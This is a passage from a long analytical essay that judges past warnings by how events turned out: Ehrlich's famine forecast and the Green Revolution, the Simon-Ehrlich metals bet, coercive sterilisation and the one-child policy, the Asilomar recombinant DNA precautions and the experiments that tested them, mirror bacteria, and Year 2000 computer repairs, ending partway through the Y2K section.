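His defenders often say that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America, prevented the famine. If so, the absence of famine is weak evidence against the warning.

The plant breeder Norman Borlaug began work on wheat in Mexico in 1944, in a programme the Rockefeller Foundation had started the year before. Traditional wheat grows tall and falls over when fertiliser makes its heads of grain heavy. Borlaug crossed it with a short Japanese variety to get plants that could carry the weight. He released the first of them in 1962 and visited India in 1963. The Indian government imported about 250 tonnes of Mexican dwarf wheat seed in 1965 and 18,000 tonnes in 1966. In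 the spring of 1968, as Ehrlich's book was reaching the shops, Indian farmers harvested about a third more wheat than ever before. An American aid official, William Gaud, had coined the phrase "Green Revolution" that March.

Farming was already changing before either book was published, so neither can have caused the change. This rules out the simplest form of the defence. The forecast could count as a self-defeating prophecy only if earlier warnings prompted the change.

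Warnings about food clearly helped to spread the new seed developed in Mexico, although the original work there had more to do with that country's poor yields. In 1951 advisers to the Rockefeller Foundation urged it to take its Mexican methods to other countries, partly because they feared that hunger and crowding would bring unrest and communism. In 1959 a team that the Ford Foundation had sent to India warned that the country would be 28 million tonnes of grain short by 1966 if it did not speed up production. After the drought of 1965, President Johnson released American grain to India a little at a time and pressed its government to invest in farming. Indian ministers also had strong reasons of their own to stop depending on him, so it is hard to divide the credit among these causes. The later books may also have made it easier to raise money for crop research in the 1970s, but nobody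 seems to have measured that.

Many admirers credit Borlaug's new crops with saving a billion people from starvation, which Econlib (2014) calls an apparent exaggeration, noting that India's whole population in 1971 was 548 million. The economists Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated the crops' effects more carefully in 2021. Breeders had improved different crops at different times, so a country growing mostly wheat gained earlier than one growing mostly cassava. Comparing such countries allowed the economists to separate the effect of the seed from other changes. They found that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They also estimated that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in the developing world in 2010 would have been 17% lower.

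They also estimated that the delay would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010. Better harvests lowered death rates, but they lowered birth rates by more, because families with higher incomes had fewer children. This suggests that the delay would have led to a poorer world with larger families, which is far less severe than hundreds of millions of people starving. But the estimate is a net figure over 45 years, so it doesn't rule out famines in particular places. India without dwarf wheat would have needed to import a great deal of grain in the 1970s, when grain was expensive.

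In any case, Ehrlich can't claim to have been right on the grounds that action prevented the deaths he forecast, because he wrote that they would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". In the 1971 edition he discussed the Green Revolution and allowed that it might provide "only a decade or two" of extra time. The 1967 science panel can make that claim, because it said what sort of effort would be needed, and governments and foundations made a good part of that effort.

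### The bet over metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper after inflation. Anyone who expected growing scarcity could take the other side, choosing any materials and any end date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the $1,000 basket cost more in real terms ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

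World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five metals fell in price. The basket lost more than half its value, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win does not prove that he understood the world better, though people still cite it as proof. In their 2010 paper *Luck or Skill?*, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in a little over 60% of all ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. The timing favored Simon, because metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation and oil shocks of the 1970s, and a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985.

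That result doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate trials, and six wins in ten could be chance. The bet also covered five metals and no food, and metal prices depend on wars, recessions and cartels as well as scarcity. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen environmental trends, such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. Each man was willing to bet on the measures he expected to go his way.

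### What governments did about population

In June 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her government then gave officials sterilisation targets. From 1976 to 1977, Demsas writes, it sterilised more than 8 million people, sometimes making ration cards conditional on the operation. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the campaign. Voters removed the government in March 1977, partly out of anger over sterilisation.

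Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) states that his and Anne Ehrlich's work "encouraged" the Indian programme and China's one-child policy, and that he never expressed regret. Ehrlich had argued for compulsion. In the prologue to *The Population Bomb*, he called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted the American government to help India sterilise fathers of three or more children. But India had run an official family planning programme since 1952 and had held mass vasectomy camps before the Emergency, and foreign lenders and aid officials had been urging it to do more for years. Ehrlich's book was therefore at most one influence among many. He is still responsible for what he advocated, whether or not anyone in Delhi acted on it.

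The operations also could not have prevented the famine he forecast, because preventing a birth in 1977 would have saved very little food by 1980. India avoided famine in the 1970s through harvests, imports and relief work, all of which came before or during the campaign and did not depend on it.

The Chinese case has a better documented link to a different Western warning, *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists. The team built a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affected one another, and ran it forward to 2100. If existing trends continued, the model usually showed a sudden fall in population some time in the twenty-first century. The team presented these runs as scenarios and put no date on a famine, so they cannot yet be checked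 in the way Ehrlich's forecast can. Later researchers have found that real-world data have followed some of the scenarios fairly closely. This is only weak support for the warning so far, because the scenarios that end in collapse look much like the others until about now.

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced how the method reached China. Song Jian, a mathematician who designed control systems for missiles, travelled to Europe in 1978 and met researchers who were applying the same mathematics to population. He returned with the idea that a state could control its birth rate as an engineer controls a missile. His group projected that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each, and calculated an ideal population of about 700 million. They concluded that nearly every couple should stop at one child so that the population would reach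 that level within a century. In September 1980 the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child.

Greenhalgh argues that Song's projections and his prestige as a missile scientist persuaded leaders who might have settled for a gentler rule. Other scholars think she gives Song too much weight, because senior officials were already calling for one-child families in 1979. Either way, the projections were poor guides to policy. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 but fewer than three by 1979, so the three-child projection assumed a birth rate that was already too high. The policy lasted until 2015 and led to forced abortions, heavy fines and a large excess of boys.

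### Ehrlich's defence and the verdict

Ehrlich conceded little in later life. In their 2009 retrospective, he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book's worst flaw was probably being too optimistic, because it said little about climate change and underestimated other environmental damage. In a conversation reported in the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he said that he would now give some things "different emphasis" and that a scientist whose beliefs are exactly the same as fifty years earlier must work in a dull field.

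Some of Ehrlich's critics dismiss his wider claim about the environment too quickly. Dorling attacks a formula that Ehrlich and Holdren published in 1971, in which environmental impact equals population times consumption per person times a factor for technology. He correctly points out that population times consumption per person is total consumption, but wrongly infers that the damage "has nothing to do with population numbers". Total consumption still depends on how many people are consuming. Dorling has a better case on which factor is easiest or most decent to change, a question the formula doesn't address. Ehrlich's forecast of famine was a separate claim, about food and with dates attached, and it still failed.

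The mechanism was partly real, because more people do need more food. Demographers also forecast population growth very accurately, but Ehrlich and the Paddocks wrongly assumed that farmers could not keep up with it. The famines that did happen had mostly political causes.

The forecast famine toll for the 1970s was about thirty times too high, and the world death rate fell, though Ehrlich had said nothing could stop it from rising. The timing was also wrong. The mid-1970s food crisis slightly supports the Paddocks' date, but it passed within a few years, and the larger famines that Ehrlich expected afterwards did not happen.

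Crop research and investment in farming were worth their cost many times over. The science panel had recommended both, and Borlaug and the Indian government were already doing them. Compulsory sterilisation, which was also part of the response, was a grave wrong and prevented no famine.

Critics who cite Ehrlich to show that specialists raise false alarms have therefore chosen the wrong person. The 1967 panel gave a sound warning, although its members may have overestimated how much would depend on population control. Responsibility for the failed forecast lies with Ehrlich, a biologist writing outside his field, with the Paddocks, and with the specialists, including Bonner, who told the public that everyone serious agreed.

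## Testing the feared hazard by experiment: recombinant DNA

Unlike Ehrlich, the biologists who warned about gene splicing gave no figures or dates to check. But they could test their warning in a way he couldn't, by trying to cause the harm on a small scale in a sealed laboratory.

Besides its main chromosome, a bacterium often has small loops of DNA called plasmids. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by Talbot, describes how biologists take a plasmid out of the cell, cut it open with an enzyme and mix it with DNA from another species that they have cut in the same way. Some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside, forming recombinant DNA. The biologists put the loops back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit the foreign piece. That piece is usually one gene or less, while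 the bacterium has thousands of its own genes.

The bacterium they used most, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his group considered growing the hybrid in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object. He worried that if such bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might carry tumour genes from person to person. Berg asked other colleagues, found that some shared the worry, and put off that part of the experiment.

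*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists other harms that scientists imagined in those years. They included drug-resistant microbes, new plant diseases, and gut bacteria able to digest cellulose, the fibre in plants.

Some reassuring evidence about SV40 already existed, because the virus had contaminated early polio vaccine. In January 1973 Berg and others held a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that data on several million vaccinated people suggested no change in their cancer rates, though a fuller search was still needed.

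### From a letter to a rulebook

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made splicing DNA far easier. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy, and *Science* published their letter that September. They wrote that splicing might produce new hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and that some of these could endanger laboratory workers and the public.

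The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The request had no legal force, but Grace found that scientists universally heeded it.

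The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most of the scientists were molecular biologists, who knew the technique well but often knew little about infectious disease. After one panel proposed detailed safety rules for work with plasmids, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. Fredrickson reports that they sheepishly admitted having too little experience. The warning therefore came from specialists in the technology rather than specialists in the hazard.

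On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement, with only four or five voting against it. One of them was James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter. When he had called for an end to the pause earlier in the week, Singer had asked him what had changed in six months.

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. They wanted strict rules at first, to be changed as knowledge improved, and said that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". They gave high priority to research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory.

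In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and bound everyone it funded. The guidelines set out four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Biological containment meant using microbes that could hardly live outside a laboratory.

| Level | Main requirement |
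|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | An isolated building or area, with airtight cabinets that staff reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | K-12 or its plasmids weakened further, with laboratory proof that the inserted DNA hardly ever survives outside |
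| EK3 | The same, confirmed by tests in animals and other relevant surroundings |

Each permitted experiment needed a combination of the two kinds. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) also lists experiments the NIH banned, such as splicing DNA from the most dangerous microbes, cloning the gene for botulinum toxin, or releasing any recombinant organism outdoors.

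### Trying to make the harm happen

An escaped bacterium could cause an epidemic only if it survived in the gut, multiplied there or passed its foreign DNA to other bacteria, and then made people ill. Researchers could test each step separately.

K-12 came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s. Biologists had grown it in laboratories ever since, and it had lost much of its ability to live anywhere else. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, tested this and published their results in *Nature* in 1975. A handful of volunteers swallowed billions of the bacteria, and the researchers looked for K-12 in their stools. The strain passed through alive but disappeared within days without settling in the gut.

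A trial on so few people would normally prove little, because even if none of 30 subjects has a bad result, the true rate could be close to one in ten. The large dose makes up for much of this weakness. Singer estimates that a worker might accidentally swallow a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria, so the volunteers took about a million times as many.

Because K-12 survived passage through the gut, it might still transfer its plasmid to the bacteria that normally live there. The guidelines therefore required plasmids that can't promote their own transfer. Such a plasmid can spread only if its host picks up a second plasmid of a different type, which can then carry it into a third bacterium. When researchers imitated natural conditions, they usually could not detect this. People taking antibiotics were a possible exception, since the drugs remove competing bacteria, and the guidelines advised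 them not to do the work for the time being.

In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Some of the most telling evidence came from researchers who had tried to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from bacteria that cause dysentery and other illnesses. The attempts failed. Harmful bacteria need many traits at once, including the ability to cling to the gut wall and resist the body's defences, and K-12 lacked several of them. Talbot describes the outcome as a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserted DNA cannot make it cause disease.

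The consensus was narrower than it sounded to people outside the meeting. Several participants, including the population biologist Bruce Levin, mostly agreed about K-12 itself but complained afterwards that the published summary left out the chance that K-12 might transfer its new DNA to hardier strains.

The Falmouth meeting also left the original fear about tumour viruses unsettled, because a bacterium that did not itself cause disease might still deliver a virus. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested this and published the results in *Science* in 1979. They used polyoma, a relative of SV40 that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not infect people. Under P4 containment, they inserted the whole polyoma genome into a plasmid and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12.

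They then compared how well different forms of the virus infected mice. The virus itself infected them at very small doses. Viral DNA without its protein coat also infected them, but only at much larger doses. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA infected none, whether swallowed or injected. The plasmid purified from the bacteria did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA became infectious again when the team cut it out of the plasmid. This showed that the bacteria had been carrying a working genome. The team concluded that putting the virus's DNA into K-12 made it less infectious by many powers of ten.

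Some of the companion experiments were less reassuring. When the group replaced the plasmid with a virus that infects bacteria, and gave it two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end, injecting it infected some mice. Purified recombinant DNA also caused tumours in newborn hamsters, although live bacteria carrying it did not. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* in 1979 that colleagues were reading the results as a general clearance when the experiments had revealed a new way of passing on an infection. They were right that the results were not uniformly negative. But people do not accidentally inject themselves with large amounts of purified DNA, and anyone who did would run a similar risk with DNA taken straight from the virus. Live bacteria in the gut, the route that had frightened Pollack, produced no infections.

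A 1977 discovery in basic biology provided a further reason for calm. Several groups found that the genes of animals and plants contain long stretches that a cell must cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* would seldom produce anything, harmful or not. The Asilomar participants had ranked experiments with random mammalian DNA among the most suspect because nobody knew this yet. Fredrickson points out that the answers would have to come from the experiments they restricted.

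### How the rules loosened and what they cost

The NIH published the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978. The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments, exempted others, and required two members of each university's safety committee to come from outside the institution. From then until 1982, officials amended the rules about every three months, nearly always to relax them.

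This case does not quite fit the model of testing first and relaxing the rules afterwards. The Asilomar statement called for research on the hazards in early 1975, but the NIH did not propose a programme to assess them until April 1979, four months after the first big relaxation. The polyoma results were also not published until 1979. The 1978 revision was based mainly on the Falmouth meeting, later meetings about viruses and plant diseases, and what was already known about K-12. The rules also slowed the research that could have justified changing them, because they required the polyoma experiment to use a weakened strain and a P4 laboratory.

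The absence of known harm in later years is better evidence of safety than its absence in the first few years, when containment was strict. By 1983, after several years of looser rules, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Officials had first relaxed the rules for the experiments they thought safest, so this record is much weaker evidence about the kinds of work that stayed restricted.

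The voluntary pause was a small burden on researchers because it lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The years of regulation that followed were a heavier burden. Laboratories had to build or borrow expensive facilities, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. A board of residents that included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a full vote in either house.

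The rules affected the race to make human insulin. In September 1978 a Harvard group under Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British site built for germ warfare research, because it needed a high-containment laboratory to work with the human gene. The trip failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. A rival team working with the new company Genentech built the gene chemically, so much lighter rules applied, and announced success that same month. The rules therefore hurt some scientists more than they delayed the drug. Nobody seems to have measured how much they delayed other medicines.

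### What the tests did not cover

The experiments showed that one weakened strain of one species could safely carry most foreign genes, but they could not rule out that altering a microbe that already causes disease would make it more dangerous. Both the Asilomar statement and the 1976 guidelines had treated such work separately, and later events suggest that they were right to do so.

In 2001 an Australian team reported that it had added a single mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. The researchers were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice of a breed that normally resists mousepox, as well as many vaccinated mice. In 2011 groups in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Flu researchers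 then agreed to a pause of their own, which lasted about a year.

The Asilomar organisers had also left out deliberate misuse, though one of their working groups called for a treaty to ban military uses. At the end of the meeting, a member of the Soviet delegation said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace around 2015 that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. That may have been true then, but it is weak evidence of what a better-equipped laboratory could make later.

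In February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting, about 300 people met at Asilomar to reconsider it. They included historians, ethicists and security specialists as well as biologists. The programme covered much of what participants in the first meeting had excluded or never imagined, such as biological weapons, organisms designed for release outdoors, artificial cells and the use of AI in biology. Critics were already calling the 1975 meeting too narrow while it was under way. A group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it.

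### Mirror bacteria

Participants at the 2025 meeting discussed a recent warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

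In December 2024 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, such as glycerol, and might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. They recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to support attempts.

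The group had some advantages over the scientists who met in 1975. It included immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists as well as people who build cells, and it published a technical report of about 300 pages with the warning. Several members, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal, so they were warning against their own research. Stopping early is also easier here, because no laboratory or company yet depends on mirror cells.

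Their warning is much harder to test. The polyoma team could work with a mouse virus in a feeble bacterium, but no harmless version of a mirror bacterium exists, and making a mirror bacterium to see what it does is what the people warning about it want to prevent. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. A strong immune response or very poor growth could weaken the case for concern considerably.

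Scientists continued the discussion in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Much of the argument is now about where research should stop. Adamala's group did not want to ban individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machine that makes a cell's proteins, would help to produce such molecules but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that whole mirror organisms are still remote and that fear of them should not halt research on the molecules.

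### A false alarm or a sensible precaution

Watson came to regard the whole recombinant DNA episode as a false alarm. He thought scientists had frightened the public about a danger they had no evidence for, and then had to spend years fighting the resulting rules. He was right that the alarm was false for ordinary work with K-12. By October 1977, one of the scientists who had asked for the pause was also telling Congress that the evidence did not support the original concern.

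Watson's case was weaker in February 1975 than it later became. Anderson and Smith had good evidence that K-12 did not settle in the gut, but the Falmouth workshop and the polyoma tests were still years away. Fredrickson, who issued the 1976 guidelines as director of the NIH, argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar must ignore everything learned afterwards, including both the absence of disasters and the benefits of the research. He had an interest in arguing this, but his rule is the right one for deciding whether the warning was justified.

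Grace finds that the dangers were "close to non-existent", but notes that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. She also points out that people could advise caution without thinking harm was likely, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a precaution with few drawbacks. Still, those who thought the risk was even smaller made the more accurate forecast.

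She is less sure that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Safety rules might also halve the chance of escape for a microbe that would otherwise escape about once a month. If the microbe causes a brief stomach ache, that halves the harm, but if it could destroy civilisation, that only delays its escape by about a month. The scientists could have moved risky experiments into stricter categories, but it is uncertain whether they would have agreed to give up most of their field.

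Whether or not the feared hazard was real, the Asilomar precautions made researchers learn safer habits. Molecular biology had attracted many chemists and physicists with little training in handling microbes, and some sucked virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth. Ordinary germs were a real danger in laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died.

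The mechanism the biologists feared was possible in principle, because bacteria can carry a working tumour-virus genome. But K-12 neither settled in the gut nor passed the infection on to mice. Routine work with K-12 posed either no serious danger or one far too small to detect, so that part of the warning was a false alarm. The separate concern about altering organisms that already cause disease was sound.

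As advice, the warning was well timed, because it came before the technique had spread to thousands of laboratories.

The pause was justified, given how little harm it did and how little anyone knew in 1974. The later rules are harder to defend in full, because the NIH took eighteen months after Falmouth to relax them and could have started testing the hazard much earlier.

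## Comparing those who prepared with those who did not: the Year 2000 computer problem

Software engineers, like the biologists, could deliberately produce the harm they feared, by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what happened at midnight. But the greatest fear about the year 2000 was that faults would occur all over the world on the same night, and nobody could test for that because each test covered only one machine or one factory. After the date, people could also check the warnings by comparing countries and firms that had spent years on repairs with those that had done little.

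### The fault and the repairs

Storing years as two digits once saved money. In the early 1960s, computer memory cost about a dollar per character, and a punched card held only 80 characters of data.

Programs that stored years as two digits miscalculated periods that ran into the new century. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) uses the example of 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005. The answer should be 7 years, but 05 − 98 gives −93, and a program that ignored the minus sign might charge 93 years' interest on a loan. Such programs also placed 2000 before 1999, because 00 is less than 99. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), repeats a story that Marks & Spencer's stock system once rejected tinned meat because it read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

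Programmers had three main ways to fix the fault. They could expand every date to four digits, which was a permanent fix but meant changing all the programs and files that shared those dates. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. The subtraction above then gives 7 again. But linked systems with different cut-offs could read 25 as different years, and every window eventually runs out. Many companies replaced the whole system, which suppliers liked to recommend because they earned more from it.

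All this suited business software, whose code programmers could usually read and change. People were more frightened by embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment such as lifts, pumps, medical devices and power-station controls. Thomas cites British government figures of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996, of which around 5% failed tests of how they handled the new dates. That would be 350 million devices, many of them sealed inside machinery or out on oil platforms. Engineers often could not reprogram these chips and had to replace them. A backup of the same design gave no protection, since both would fail at the same moment.

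### Three claims in one warning

The warning combined three claims. The first was that date faults were common. The second was that they would stop systems people depended on, not just print wrong dates. The third was that failures would spread from one system to the next faster than anyone could repair them, with a power cut stopping the telephones and the loss of telephones stopping the banks. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the others.

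Specialists' forecasts were more moderate than the headlines. In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, gave his colleagues at Cambridge University rough odds, which he later reported in *The Millennium Bug* (1999). He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than two days, at 5%, lesser but still significant disruption at 15%, and trouble caused indirectly by business failures abroad at 60%. That left a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He thought these views were fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. The Senate committee wrote in February 1999 that planes would not fall out of the sky and that a long nationwide blackout was unlikely. It did expect some disruption in the United States, possibly significant, and worse disruption abroad.

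The survival of civilisation therefore doesn't show that the engineers were wrong. They were most confident that countries and firms that had neglected the problem would suffer, and that forecast can be checked.

### Tests before the date

In 1997 Chrysler shut its assembly plant at Sterling Heights, Michigan, and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked, so nobody could get in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours stopped, so the company could not have paid its staff. Visa found that a tenth of the world's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. According to surveys cited by the President's Council, which coordinated the American effort, more than 70% of companies had encountered date faults before 2000. Date faults were plainly common, but the public had noticed almost none of them, which suggests that most were easy to fix.

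The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. About 10% of them, or 83, used dates, and 4% of those, roughly three devices, had a fault. Even three mattered, because Kraft could not sell food from a line it had failed to monitor, but most of its controllers would have worked normally without any attention.

In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips across industry to fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, they expected 0.001%, or 10 in a million. Kraft's rate of three in 832 is far above the later figure, probably because a factory controller is more likely to use dates than the average chip. The meaning of "failure" varied too. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded, concluded that a "failed" device in a power or telephone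 network had often lost only some management information, without interrupting the service.

At an aluminium plant, a date error shut down the whole system and damaged some equipment too badly for a quick restart. The control software worked out the day by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On the last day of 1996, a leap year, the result was zero, which the programmers had not allowed for. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time and took over by hand. The fault was a leap-year error rather than the two-digit one, but it shows that identical software can fail in two places on the same day and that a few hours' warning can be enough for staff to step in.

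Anderson's own university, Cambridge, provided a broader check. Its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from kitchens to particle accelerators and aircraft, and in 1999 they reported on their systems. Most of the faulty ones needed only a new date typed in after the holiday. Some needed patches from suppliers, and a few, including two door-access systems and three burglar alarms, needed replacing. Anderson concluded that none of the faults found would have seriously harmed the university's operations even if everyone had ignored them until January. He based this judgement on the departments' reports, and nobody tested it by leaving the systems unrepaired. But he published it three weeks before the date, when events could still have proved him wrong.

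There was less evidence about cascading failures, because testing a single system can't produce one. Anderson pointed to the IRA's Bishopsgate bomb of 1993, which destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of London firms. Some banks could not reach their data for days, yet he knew of no firm that closed as a result. This is reassuring about how quickly firms recover, but less so for a failure that also disrupts the suppliers of replacement computers.

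### The places that did less

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin made the fullest case that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. He relied on comparisons with places that had done little to prepare, which are the most informative cases when a predicted disaster does not happen.

Italy was his main example. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and later that year the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most foreign specialists thought even those repairs were inadequate. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments made plans to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. When the new year came, Italy's reported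 problems were minor, such as court computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century.

His second comparison used small firms. In one American survey, more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing to prepare. Few of them reported problems when they reopened in January.

Quiggin's other argument was based on the failures reported in 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounts already had to handle the year 2000. Gartner, a technology research company, had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system by late 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

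That conclusion is slightly too strong. If such failures were independent, seeing none in 1999 would still be consistent with an expected number as high as three, and so with about six in the years that followed. Six would have been embarrassing but not catastrophic. A bigger problem is that accounting programs process future dates, while a pump controller uses only today's date and so gives no early sign of trouble. The quiet financial year was therefore good evidence about accounting programs but not about machinery, for which people had to rely on clock tests.

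Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure". Organisations would repair in advance the few systems that had to run without interruption, and fix the rest only if they broke. Programmers deal with most other bugs this way.

### How good were the replies?

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered four reasons for it. Information about other countries had been poor, countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and emergency plans had worked better than expected. Other defenders of the repairs added that unprepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from patches made elsewhere.

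Poor information explains why the forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't explain why so little broke.

Lower dependence on computers is a good explanation for the calm in some countries. The research firm IDC cited the calm in places such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to argue that other countries had overspent. New Zealand's Year 2000 commissioner, Basil Logan, replied that those economies relied much less on technology. Barton reports the exchange in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*. But Logan's explanation does not fit Italy, as Quiggin pointed out, or South Korea. By 1998, Anderson had noticed that large British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while their Korean and Czech counterparts, with similar equipment, did nothing. South Korea's reported problems included a heating failure in the apartments of about 900 families and a court that summoned 170 people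 to appear in 1900.

The claim about late repairs has some support. When the United Nations first called national coordinators together in December 1998, about 120 countries sent delegates, and the head of the American effort thought half of them weren't sure why they had come. By the next meeting, in June 1999, nearly all of more than 170 countries had a serious programme. Late starters also paid much less. Repairing a line of code cost one or two dollars in 1996 but a few cents by the end, because programmers had built tools that found and corrected dates automatically.

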